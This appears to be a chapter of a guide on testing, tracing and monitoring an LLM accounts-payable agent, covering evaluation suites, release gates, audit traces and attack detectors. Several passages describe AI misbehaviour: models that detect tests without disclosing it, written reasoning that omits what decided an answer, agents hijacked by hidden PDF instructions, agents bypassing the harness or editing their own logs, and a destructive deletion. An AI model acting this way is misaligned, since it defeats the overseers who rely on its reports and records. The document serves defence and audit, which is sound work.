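The owner of the 2018 invoice classifier would have tested a new version on held-out data (past invoices excluded from training). The same version would have given the same invoice the same score every time, so one run would have been enough to measure its accuracy on that data. The earlier checklists treated validating each version once as good practice.

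That isn't enough for an agent. The company may edit the prompt several times a week, and identical runs can give different results. A correct answer may also hide a skipped check. The company therefore needs an evaluation suite, a stored set of test cases with scoring rules that it runs again after each change. For the accounts-payable agent, the suite could group cases by what would go wrong if the agent failed them:

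| Risk | Example case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | The contract counts 30 days from delivery, not from the invoice date | Exact: supplier, amount and due date |
| Payment that should wait | The invoice has no order number and two open orders match it | Exact: no payment call, and a question to the clerk |
| Skipped or wrong tool call | The warehouse received 380 of 400 cartons | Exact: the agent looked up the right receipt before it called the payment tool |
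| Output that other software can't read | Any ordinary invoice | Exact: the note contains the order number in the agreed place |
| Injected instructions | Hidden text in the PDF asks for payment to a new account | Exact: no call that the hidden text asked for |
| Misleading note to the clerk | The price is 2% above the order | Model-based: the records support every statement in the note |

Exact checks are ordinary code. They cost almost nothing to run, give the same result every time and aren't affected by flattering wording, so the company should use them wherever possible. It should check which calls the agent made and with what inputs, but it shouldn't require one fixed sequence of calls, because an agent may correctly find a purchase order by supplier name instead of by number. The company should run these tests in a copy of its finance systems, where a wrong payment call does no harm.

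In an injection test, an attempted call should count as a failure even if the payment system would have refused it, because the test measures how easily text can steer the model. The company should repeat each attack several times with different wording and add new attacks as they become known.

The test cases can come from past invoices, failures in live use and clerks who know the awkward suppliers. Commey also recommends hard negatives, which resemble another case but need a different answer. For example, two invoices might be identical except that one supplier's contract counts the payment period from delivery. A prompt that gets only one of them right may be applying the same rule to both.

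Each time an employee rewrites the prompt to fix a failed test case, that case becomes weaker evidence of how well the application handles other work. Tursio, the database-search company that rewrote its prompts for new models, had this problem with its original tests. A company should therefore keep some test cases hidden from the people who write the prompts, and replace them when their contents become known.

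### When a model does the grading

No simple program can decide whether a note to the clerk is misleading, and people can't read hundreds of notes after every edit. Many companies therefore instruct a second model to judge the output. Commey cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for rough comparisons, but it is little evidence of how well a model can judge a specialised question, such as whether a note misstates a contract.

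Model-based graders are known to be biased toward longer answers, confident answers and answers from their own model family. When they compare two answers, the order can also affect the verdict. The company can reduce these errors by swapping the order, using a grader from another family and asking narrow questions. "Does the note state any amount that is absent from the records?" leaves less room for subjective judgment than "Is this a good note?" If a note quotes a supplier's email that contains injected text, that text can also manipulate the grader, which is another reason to score injection tests with exact checks.

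Even a grader that appears unbiased can make a regression harder to detect. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of good notes and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. If the share of good notes falls from 95% to 90%, the measured pass rate falls from 91.75% to 88.5%. The measured drop is 3.25 points instead of 5, so the company needs about three times as many cases to detect it. To learn these error rates, the company has to compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample that includes plenty of bad notes.

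When a model grades test answers, reviewing only the ones it marked wrong can't reveal how many wrong answers it passed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to easy questions, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review those marked wrong. The second model judged that only about 3% of them might have been right, but it didn't review the answers marked right.

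The grader is a model too, so its provider will eventually retire it. When Kelly and colleagues had two models label the same failures, the models agreed on the main cause 84% of the time, but one called 40% of the failures near misses and the other 32%. The relevance study by Yu and colleagues also used models as graders, and one model swap sharply reduced their agreement with people.

If the company replaces its grader and edits its prompt in the same week, it can't tell which change affected the scores. It should pin the grader's version and save the agent's old outputs. Before switching graders, it can have both score those outputs and compare each grader's scores with the human verdicts. It then needs to recalculate the old grader's scores before putting them on the same chart as the new ones.

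### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the agent currently passes 95% of cases and an edit lowers this to 90%. The failure rate doubles, but a small suite could easily miss it. The usual calculation accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number of independent cases for each version is approximately

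n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With pass rates of 0.95 and 0.90, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 431 cases for each version. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. With only 100 cases for each version, the pass rate would have to drop to about 82% for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Commey suggests roughly 400 to 600 cases to detect a five-point difference. That is about right for an agent that passes more than 90% of its cases, but detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250. Smaller changes need many more cases. If Anthropic's 3% drop had been a fall from 90% to 87%, a reliable test would have needed about 1,770 cases for each version, so it isn't surprising that weeks of testing could miss it.

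A paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same cases, can need fewer cases. Suppose the edit breaks 6% of cases and fixes 1%, so the pass rate again falls by five points. Cases with the same result under both versions no longer add noise, so about 218 cases are enough. Pairing helps because both prompts usually fail on the same difficult invoices, and it would not reduce the number of cases needed if their failures were unrelated.

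These numbers assume independent cases. Ten wordings of one invoice, or ten runs of it, are not ten independent cases. Repeated runs measure how much the agent's results vary on that invoice, but not how it handles invoices from other suppliers.

Even a perfect test result is limited evidence about rare and serious failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, so 300 such trials rule out a 1% failure rate with only about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials. This is a good reason to rely on the payment system's own limits for the worst errors and to use the test suite for frequent ones.

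### Right once and right every time

A packaging supplier sends an invoice every month, and the clerks expect the agent to handle it correctly each time. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of handling each invoice correctly, independent of the others, it has about an 89% chance of getting through a year without an error. An average score doesn't show this, so the company should also measure how often the agent succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task.

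Kelly and colleagues did this for 18 models in November 2026. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants, and they ran every question six times. If a model gets a question right in five of its six runs, its score for a single try is 5/6, or 83%. Its score for four tries is the share of all possible sets of four runs in which every answer is right. Only five of the 15 possible sets exclude the failed run, so that score is 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct tries on all four questions in a family.

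| Model | One try | Four tries on one question, all right | Sixteen tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but more than 29 points behind on the strictest measure. The results are still better than random errors would produce. If each try had an independent 93.4% chance of success, Fable 5.2 would get all 16 tries right only 34% of the time. Its actual rate was 73.7%, because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions it sometimes failed.

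A company should treat consistent and intermittent failures differently. One run is enough to reveal an invoice that the agent always gets wrong, and someone can then change the prompt or send that supplier's invoices to a clerk. If the agent fails on an invoice one time in six, one run has a 17% chance of revealing it and four runs have a 52% chance. A test suite with only one version of each invoice could also easily miss a weakness, because for the 12 strongest models, most families of question variants with any failure had failures on only one variant.

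The percentages don't carry over to office work because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, and they tested single answers without tools. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are most relevant to an agent that reads scanned delivery notes.

### Contracts, risk groups and release gates

Once the company has its results, somebody has to decide whether the new version goes live. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that companies make this decision in advance. They wrote mainly about updates by providers, but the method works equally well for prompt edits. It has three parts:

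1. A production contract states what the application must do, with measurable thresholds.
2. A test suite groups cases by risk and gives each group its own score, so that gains in one group can't hide losses in another.
3. A compatibility gate compares those scores with the contract. If any group misses its threshold, the gate holds back the change until someone has reviewed it.

In their example, a programming assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted JSON every time and never write code that fails a security test. In Commey's experiment, a gate that checked each group of tests separately would have blocked the full system prompt, even though that prompt raised Qwen's total score.

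Chishti and colleagues tried the method with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. They found changes that a deployer would want to know about, such as Sonnet 4 writing JavaScript instead of Python on one task and Opus 4.5 wrapping its output in extra data. But they ran the prompts by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show exact model versions, and repeated each one only three to five times. One Sonnet 4 function passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which they read as a possible sign of a hidden change by the provider. Ordinary variation is at least as likely, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. The trial shows that a small team can write such tests, but not how often a gate would catch a harmful change or block a good one.

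They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, which matters because chance can make a gate reject a good version or pass a bad one. If the gate requires more than 95 passes out of 100, a version with a true pass rate of 97% would fail about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 9% of the time. Even if the agent formats 25 out of 25 notes correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 11%.

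Testing groups separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the company tests six groups independently at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. After an alarm, the company can retest that group with fresh cases, but it shouldn't rerun the same cases until they pass.

For the accounts-payable agent, a sensible gate would block any version that prepares a payment it should have held back, and require a person to examine every such case. For note quality, it could require that the new version not be clearly worse than the current one in a paired comparison. The gate's rules should name who can overrule it, because someone will want to release an urgent fix that has not passed. Anthropic's new rules add a waiting period and a gradual release after the gate for any change that might lower quality, so that live use can reveal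 problems the test suite missed.

### Models that suspect a test

Such testing assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and they don't always disclose it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

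A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that suspecting a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. A company can't use such percentages to correct its own test results.

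These tests covered safety and alignment, and none measured whether a model reads payment terms differently when it infers that it may be in a test. The concern is greatest for the test cases that look most like traps, such as those with injected instructions or an opportunity to exceed the agent's permissions. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" dated 1 January makes the test easy to recognise. The company can instead use real past invoices, with the same tools and amount of surrounding correspondence as in live work. It can also have clerks check a random sample of live invoices and compare the error rate with the suite's result on similar cases. If the agent does much better in the suite, the company should trust the live error rate.

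## What should a record of an agent's tool calls contain, and what can it prove?

When an agent makes a mistake in live work, the company needs a record of what it did, written by other software while the agent was working. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence because the model writes it afterwards, as with the apology that followed the Replit deletion.

Engineers usually keep this record as a trace, which links the steps of one task. A trace is made up of spans, each recording one step, such as a model call or a tool call. Every span contains the trace's ID, its own ID, its start and end times, and the ID of the span that started it. Software can use these to arrange the steps as a tree, even if several machines recorded them. Engineers developed traces to find out which part of a large website was slow or broken. An auditor also wants to know who allowed each step, and a company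 usually has to add that information.

### One invoice as a trace

Here is a shortened trace for the 400-carton invoice. The full trace would also include spans for extracting the PDF's text and looking up the supplier, and a model call before every tool call.

| Span | Started by | Time | Step | What the span records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 12 June, 09:14:02 | Request | An email to the invoices mailbox starts the task; accounts-payable agent, version 12, acting for the finance department |
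| 2 | 1 | 09:14:03 | Retrieval | The contract search returns document C-208: payment 30 days after delivery |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:05 | Model call | Model requested, model that answered, prompt version 41; the response is a call to the order search |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:08 | Purchase-order lookup | Input: 7731. Result: 400 cartons at €12 |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:12 | Warehouse lookup | Input: 7731. Result: 400 cartons received on 10 June |
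| 6 | 1 | 09:14:21 | Payment proposal | Input: supplier 318, €4,800, due 10 July. Destination: payment system. Policy decision: allowed. Result: draft 9027 |
| 7 | 6 | 11:32:40 | Approval | A named clerk approves draft 9027 with this amount, account and date |
| 8 | 6 | 10 July, 06:00:00 | Result | The bank confirms that €4,800 has left the company's account |

Span 6 produces only a draft. The material effect, meaning the change that matters to the company, comes four weeks later in span 8. By then the agent's task is long over, and the approval and the bank's confirmation come from other systems. If those systems don't store the trace ID or the draft number, the trace ends at the draft.

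For the 2018 fraud classifier, one line with the invoice's fields, the model version, the score and the clerk's decision was a full account of what happened. Anyone who doubted the score could run the same version on the same fields and get it again. The audit items in the earlier checklists suit this kind of system, since they cover model inventories, change logs and documented training. The EU expert group came closest to asking for a trace when it asked whether an organisation could trace a decision back to a model or rule. But the carton payment depended on the contract the search found, the records the model looked up, the payment system's rules and the clerk, and a mistake could have started with any of them.

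### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for traces, so that monitoring products from different companies can read them. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to spans and their fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the basic tree, which has an `invoke_agent` span for the whole task and, below it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

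OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's ID and version, the model the deployer requested, and the model that generated the response. If a provider forwards requests to a newer model and reports the new name, comparing the last two fields will reveal the change.

A call through MCP may reach a connector that another company runs. According to a final Model Context Protocol standards document, the request can carry the trace's identifiers in its `_meta` field, which lets the connector add its own spans to the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *MCP Attributes (Moved)* lists fields for the session, protocol version, resource and method, such as `tools/call`. Another listed method is a notice that a connector's list of tools has changed. A company that records these notices can find out when a lookup connector gained a tool for editing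 supplier records. However, Elastic, which sells monitoring software, explains that automatic tracing for Node.js applications captures web requests and database queries, while developers have to add spans for MCP tool calls themselves.

The conventions are still unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so that the group behind them could work faster. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry's (2026) announcements from late October to mid-November don't mention a stable version.

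Field names in the conventions can change, which complicates audits. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). An auditor who searches two years of traces for only the new name will miss the traces that use the old one. A company can use the conventions now, but it should store their version number with each trace.

The default settings are a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording a tool's inputs and results opt-in, because they may contain sensitive information. With the defaults, span 6 would record that the agent called the payment tool, that the call took 0.4 seconds and that no error occurred, but not the supplier or the amount. An engineer could use that record to look for a slow tool, but it would be almost useless to an auditor.

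Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A 10% sample is fine for measuring speed, but it would probably not include the one payment that went wrong. Companies should keep every trace for any task that can move money or change records.

### OpenAI's minimum list and the six agencies' guidance

In August 2026, OpenAI published a short list of the minimum a company should collect. The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May covers records in several chapters. The table compares both with the OpenTelemetry conventions as of April.

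| Field | OpenTelemetry | OpenAI | Six agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | No field on the tool-call span | Yes | Recorded chains of delegation |
| Agent identity | Yes, with version | Yes | Changes in identity and privileges |
| Model version | Yes, requested and answering | Not named | Not named |
| Prompt version | No separate field | Not named | Not named |
| Information the agent used | Opt-in | Relevant context, redacted | What it retrieved, and with which tools |
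| Tool and inputs | Tool name; inputs opt-in | Tool action | Tool calls |
| Destination | In part, such as the MCP resource | Yes | Not named |
| Policy decision | No field on the tool-call span | Yes | Review of triggered guardrails |
| Approval | No field on the tool-call span | Yes | Review of actions that people refused |
| Result | Opt-in, apart from errors | Yes | Yes, in readable form |
| Material effect | No | Yes | Actions taken |

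OpenAI's list is the better starting point because a company can check a trace against it line by line. The list focuses on whose authority the agent acted under. The agencies ask for more but are less specific. They want comprehensive records of an agent's actions and decision-making, including its internal reasoning, and a unified log of exchanges between agents. A company could follow this advice and still not know who started a task. The agencies also acknowledge that such logs become very large and repetitive, and they recommend storage-efficient methods without suggesting what to leave out.

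Both documents omit the model and prompt versions. OpenAI suggests that an agent's identity should include a bill of materials, a list of the software behind the agent, which could contain both versions. But a company could record every item on the minimum list without recording either version.

To turn an OpenTelemetry trace into an audit record, a company therefore has to enable the recording of inputs and results, and add its own fields for the initiator, prompt version, policy decision, approval and effect. Adding these fields to every span by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong. In June, Datadog reported that OpenTelemetry had accepted a mechanism that lets developers set a field once for every record in the same task, though the libraries for each programming language still had to implement it.

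### Investigating a wrong payment

Suppose the packaging supplier invoices the company for another 400 cartons but delivers only 380. The agent prepares a payment of €4,800, the clerk approves it because it matches the order, and the company overpays by €240. The trace contains a purchase-order lookup but no warehouse lookup, so the agent had no information about the missing cartons.

The trace doesn't explain why the agent skipped the step. In the week of the payment, the company had released prompt version 42, which told the agent to avoid unnecessary steps, to half of its invoices. On the same day, the provider had started forwarding requests to a newer model. The investigator counts the traces without a warehouse lookup:

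| Period | Model | Prompt version | Invoices | Lookup skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before | Old | 41 | 400 | 2 |
| Week of the payment | New | 41 | 200 | 1 |
| Week of the payment | New | 42 | 200 | 60 |

Without the prompt version in each trace, the last two rows would merge into one, with 61 skipped lookups out of 400. The investigator would know that something had changed that week but would have two possible causes. The company's version-control system has both prompts and the date of the edit, but it may not show which version handled each invoice. The company might well blame the provider, spend weeks testing a different model, and meanwhile start using version 42 on the other half of its invoices.

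With the prompt version recorded, the company can find the answer in minutes. The new model rarely skips the lookup with the old prompt, version 41, so the model alone didn't cause the failure. Version 42 might have been harmless with the old model, but the company can no longer test that. Either way, going back to version 41 fixes the problem.

The investigator can do some of the work without the prompt version. The missing spans identify all 61 payments that need checking against the warehouse receipts, regardless of why the spans are missing. The investigator should also read the supplier's email, in case it contained a hidden instruction to skip the lookup, but can do so only if the company kept the email or its extracted text.

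### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose the agent had written in its note to the clerk that it didn't check the receipt because the price matched the order. The note would be evidence that the model gave this reason, but it wouldn't establish what caused the model to skip the check.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

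Both models are old, and the percentages won't apply to an invoice agent. The models could also answer many of the questions without writing out any steps. Written steps are probably a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to finish without them. But the experiment shows that written reasoning can read well and still leave out what decided the answer. Traces don't solve this problem because, as Wang notes, they don't expose a model's private reasoning.

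An investigator should treat an agent's stated reason as a lead and test it. If the agent wrote that it skipped the lookup because the price matched, the company can rerun the same invoice with a price that doesn't match and see whether the agent does the lookup. To test whether the prompt's line about unnecessary steps was the cause, the company can remove that line and rerun the original invoice.

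### Why a replay may come out differently

Such tests replay the task, and the result can differ even if nothing is wrong with the trace. The model samples tokens partly at random, and the provider may have retired it. The company's records also change, so order 7731 may be closed by the time of the investigation.

During a replay, the harness can return stored results in place of the changed records, as it can when comparing two models. The agent's behavior can still vary randomly between runs, so one replay proves little. If the agent skips the lookup in six of 20 replays, the failure is clearly repeatable. If it never skips the lookup in 20 independent replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The replays only help estimate how often the failure happens, and the original trace remains the evidence of what happened on the day.

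### When a hijacked agent leaves a clean trace

If hidden text in a PDF made the agent change a supplier's bank account, as in the earlier example, the trace would show a registered agent using a valid credential to make an allowed call to the supplier register. None of this would look wrong. A cryptographic signature on the call wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because it proves only that somebody used the agent's key.

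If the trace includes the results of every tool call, the investigator can search them to find where the new account number first appeared. It would be in the text extracted from the PDF, while the register would have returned a different number. This is much stronger evidence of an attack than anything in the identity fields, but a company has it only if it stored the content.

An agent that bypasses the harness leaves no tool-call span, which is one reason to combine several sources, as OpenAI recommends. A gateway's records show what an agent attempted and with what authority, the host machine's records show that machine's state, and the harness's records help explain the purpose. For payments, the company can compare the harness's traces with the payment system's log every night. A draft in that log with no matching span means that something bypassed the harness or that the tracing failed.

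### Protecting the record from changes

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake, whether or not an attacker prompts it to. The six agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The harness or another program should write the spans and send them to a store that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

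A company can make tampering visible by chaining fingerprints like those that check prompts. For each record, software computes a short code from the record's contents and the previous code:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function that computes the code. If somebody alters record 500, its code and every later code will no longer match. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate every code from 500 onwards, so the company should send the latest code each day to a system that this person can't change, such as the external auditor's.

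The chain protects records only once they reach the store, so it can't detect a false record written by the harness or a step the harness never recorded. OpenTelemetry noted in a November post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. For an agent that prepares payments, the harness can record each proposed call before making it, and block the call if the write fails. A logging failure then stops the agent, which is inconvenient but safer than paying suppliers without a record.

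### The privacy cost of full prompts

The prompt for the payment proposal contains the supplier's email and bank details, along with records from several internal systems. A company that stores every prompt in full stores another copy of the email for every model call. It can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and having the spans refer to it.

OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that live systems with sensitive data store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the span. It hasn't yet defined a standard format for the reference, so each company or product needs its own. OpenAI also advises against collecting content indiscriminately and notes that stored prompts can create privacy obligations.

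Redaction reduces the risk but can remove evidence. If software deletes every account number before storage, nobody can trace a changed account back to the PDF. One solution is to replace each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that the account in the payment differs from the one in the register without reading either. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, someone who obtained the logs could compute the code for every plausible account number and look for a match.

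Hidden instructions are harder to redact safely, because nobody knows in advance which sentence will matter. The company could keep the original text for a few months, let only a few investigators read it, and keep the other fields for as long as the law and its auditors require. Injections stored in these logs may also steer any agent used to search them.

### When the provider runs the agent

A company that runs its own harness can record every step except what happens inside the model service. The record's model field contains whatever name the provider reports, so it wouldn't have revealed the 2025 faults in Anthropic's servers, because the models hadn't changed.

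If the provider also runs the harness, the company may see little more than the request and the final answer, so an attack like ShadowLeak could be missing from its own records. The company still has the logs from its own payment system and mail server, which show what the agent did there but not what it had read beforehand. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can supply. Customers should ask before signing the contract whether that evidence includes tool inputs, policy decisions and the exact model version.

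Even well-known products export different kinds of records. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry reported that the coding agent in VS Code exported full traces, OpenAI's Codex exported log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces was still in beta. A company that uses all three would have to combine records in different formats.

### How many companies keep such records?

There seems to be no reliable independent figure for the share of companies that could complete the investigation above, and surveys by companies that sell logging products are a weak substitute. A survey of how many companies trace their agents would also count those that use the default settings, whose traces contain no tool inputs, results or approvals. The share that could complete the investigation is therefore probably well below the share that use tracing.

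A company can check how complete its own traces are by picking 30 of last quarter's agent payments at random and trying to fill in every field in the comparison table for each. If all 30 are complete, it can be about 95% confident that no more than one in ten of that quarter's payment traces has a gap.

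## How is a running agent monitored and stopped?

The company that paid for 400 cartons but received 380 found the cause by reading traces after the payment had gone out. Monitoring can let someone find such a fault and step in while the agent is still running. Companies monitored models long before they had agents, but mostly watched the models' inputs and scores.

### Comparing live data with training data

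A model trained on one population may do badly on another. The 2018 fraud classifier, for example, might have become less reliable after the company took on many smaller suppliers. Banks usually measure such shifts with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts records into bins and compares each bin's share of the live data with its share of the training data:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

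If half of the training invoices were under €1,000 and 60% are this month, the index is 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50) + (−0.10) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.018 + 0.022, which is about 0.04. Identical shares would give 0.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its usual thresholds to work by Lewis in 1994. The analyst does nothing if the index is below 0.10 and investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the model may need rebuilding. These thresholds are the same for any sample size. When the researchers simulated samples from an unchanged population, using ten equal bins, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time with 50 records but almost never with 200.

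An agent's actions can change while its inputs look normal. When prompt version 42 made the accounts-payable agent skip warehouse lookups, the invoices were the same as before, so a PSI calculated on their amounts would have stayed near zero. The company can detect this kind of change by applying the same formula to the agent's actions. The share of invoices without a lookup rose from 0.5% to 30%, which gives a PSI of about 1.3. But no index of this kind will find a single fraudulent payment among thousands, because one payment hardly changes any bin's share.

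### What to watch instead

A company therefore needs to watch what the agent does, both in total and in individual tasks. Each of these signals can also have an innocent cause:

| Signal | Example for the accounts-payable agent | Possible problem | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Suppliers dispute more payments | A new model misreads payment terms | One supplier's own billing error |
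| Tool sequence | A payment proposal without a warehouse lookup | Prompt regression or hidden instruction | An invoice for a service, with no goods to receive |
| Destination | First payment to a new account | Fraud | The supplier changed banks |
| Failed or refused calls | The payment system rejects five drafts from one sender's invoices | Someone is testing an attack | A purchase order closed early |
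| Cost and steps | A task takes 60 model responses instead of six | Runaway loop | An unusually long invoice |
| Human corrections | Clerks reject more drafts | Falling quality | A new clerk with stricter habits |

Outcomes are the most reliable signal but often the slowest, since a supplier may take weeks to complain. Human corrections arrive sooner, and US bank regulators recommended studying them in 2011. But a fall in corrections may mean either that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading its output.

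Monitoring sequences of actions matters because steps that look reasonable on their own can add up to a violation. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches customer records, which is sensible, but then leaks data by sending it outside. The paper proposes a monitor that keeps a running score of how much data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become and how reversible its actions are. The monitor uses this score to estimate the chance that the task will end in a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, but raised false alarms 11.8% of the time.

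Some checks don't require an estimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging differences between what an agent says and what it does. If the agent writes in its note to the clerk that the receipt matches, but the trace contains no receipt lookup, ordinary code can find the contradiction and hold the draft. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other.

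Failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. An outsider usually doesn't know the names of the agent's tools or the payment system's limits, so early attempts may produce calls that the system refuses. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers live monitoring of failed calls essential, because they may show that an attacker is refining an attack. The company can group refused calls by the email that started the task and pause the sender's messages after a few refusals. This will miss an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the same product. It will also miss attempts that the model ignores, because those produce no call.

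### Regular test prompts

A company can also check directly whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompts every day and comparing the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a very cheap version that sends one token, requests one token back, and records the probabilities the model gave to possible output tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares many readings statistically. In tests on deliberately altered models, it found small changes that existing methods missed.

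Many providers don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore uses only the text of the answer. Its method searches for "border inputs", prompts where the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, so a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift the mix of answers. The method matched those that use the probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. But its high sensitivity depends on a low temperature setting, and Anthropic's recent models accept only the default.

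Both methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change affects payments. To check that, the company can run perhaps 20 stored invoices with known answers through the agent every night, in a test copy of its finance systems. The test requests should use the same account, region and model name as live work, or they may reach different servers.

One test prompt is too few to reliably detect an intermittent fault. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, 16% of requests to one model went to the wrong servers. If the routing was random for each request, a single test in that hour had a 16% chance of being misrouted, and 20 tests had a 97% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Even a misrouted test might have got a good answer and so failed to reveal the fault.

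### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a year, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Although the detector is accurate, only about one alert in 1,000 is real, because legitimate calls outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate call in 100,000.

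Published tests tend to hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. On a test set with 16% attacks, about 95% of the alerts from the detector above would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate and apply it to the company's own number of calls.

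If the company had one person review all 10,000 alerts at three minutes each, the work would take 500 hours, or about three months full-time. The reviewer would also see about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, and would soon expect each new alert to be false.

Automatic blocking is quicker, but it also stops some legitimate work. If each invoice needs five tool calls and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of calls, independently of one another, it interrupts about one invoice in 20. That may be tolerable if a block only holds a payment until the afternoon, which usually does little harm, but less so if it ends the task and a clerk has to finish it by hand.

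Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a third way to handle a blocked action. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, receives the refusal and the reason for it, then looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry.

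The most effective remedy for the base-rate problem is to run the detector on fewer calls. Suppose only 2,000 of the million calls change bank details or pay a new account, and all ten malicious calls are among them. The same detector now raises about 20 false alerts and ten real ones, so one in three is real. A person can properly investigate 30 alerts a year. The remaining calls still need limits in the systems that carry them out, because nobody would be checking them for attacks.

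### How well do model-based reviewers work?

A detector can be a language model that reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code's auto mode, safe actions such as reading a file go ahead without review. A fast first stage checks the rest and flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's isolated environment.

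Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The tests used recorded runs of real agents from the AgentDojo benchmark and synthetic runs from the AgentDrift benchmark. The table gives Claude Code's rates per action and AlignmentCheck's rates per session.

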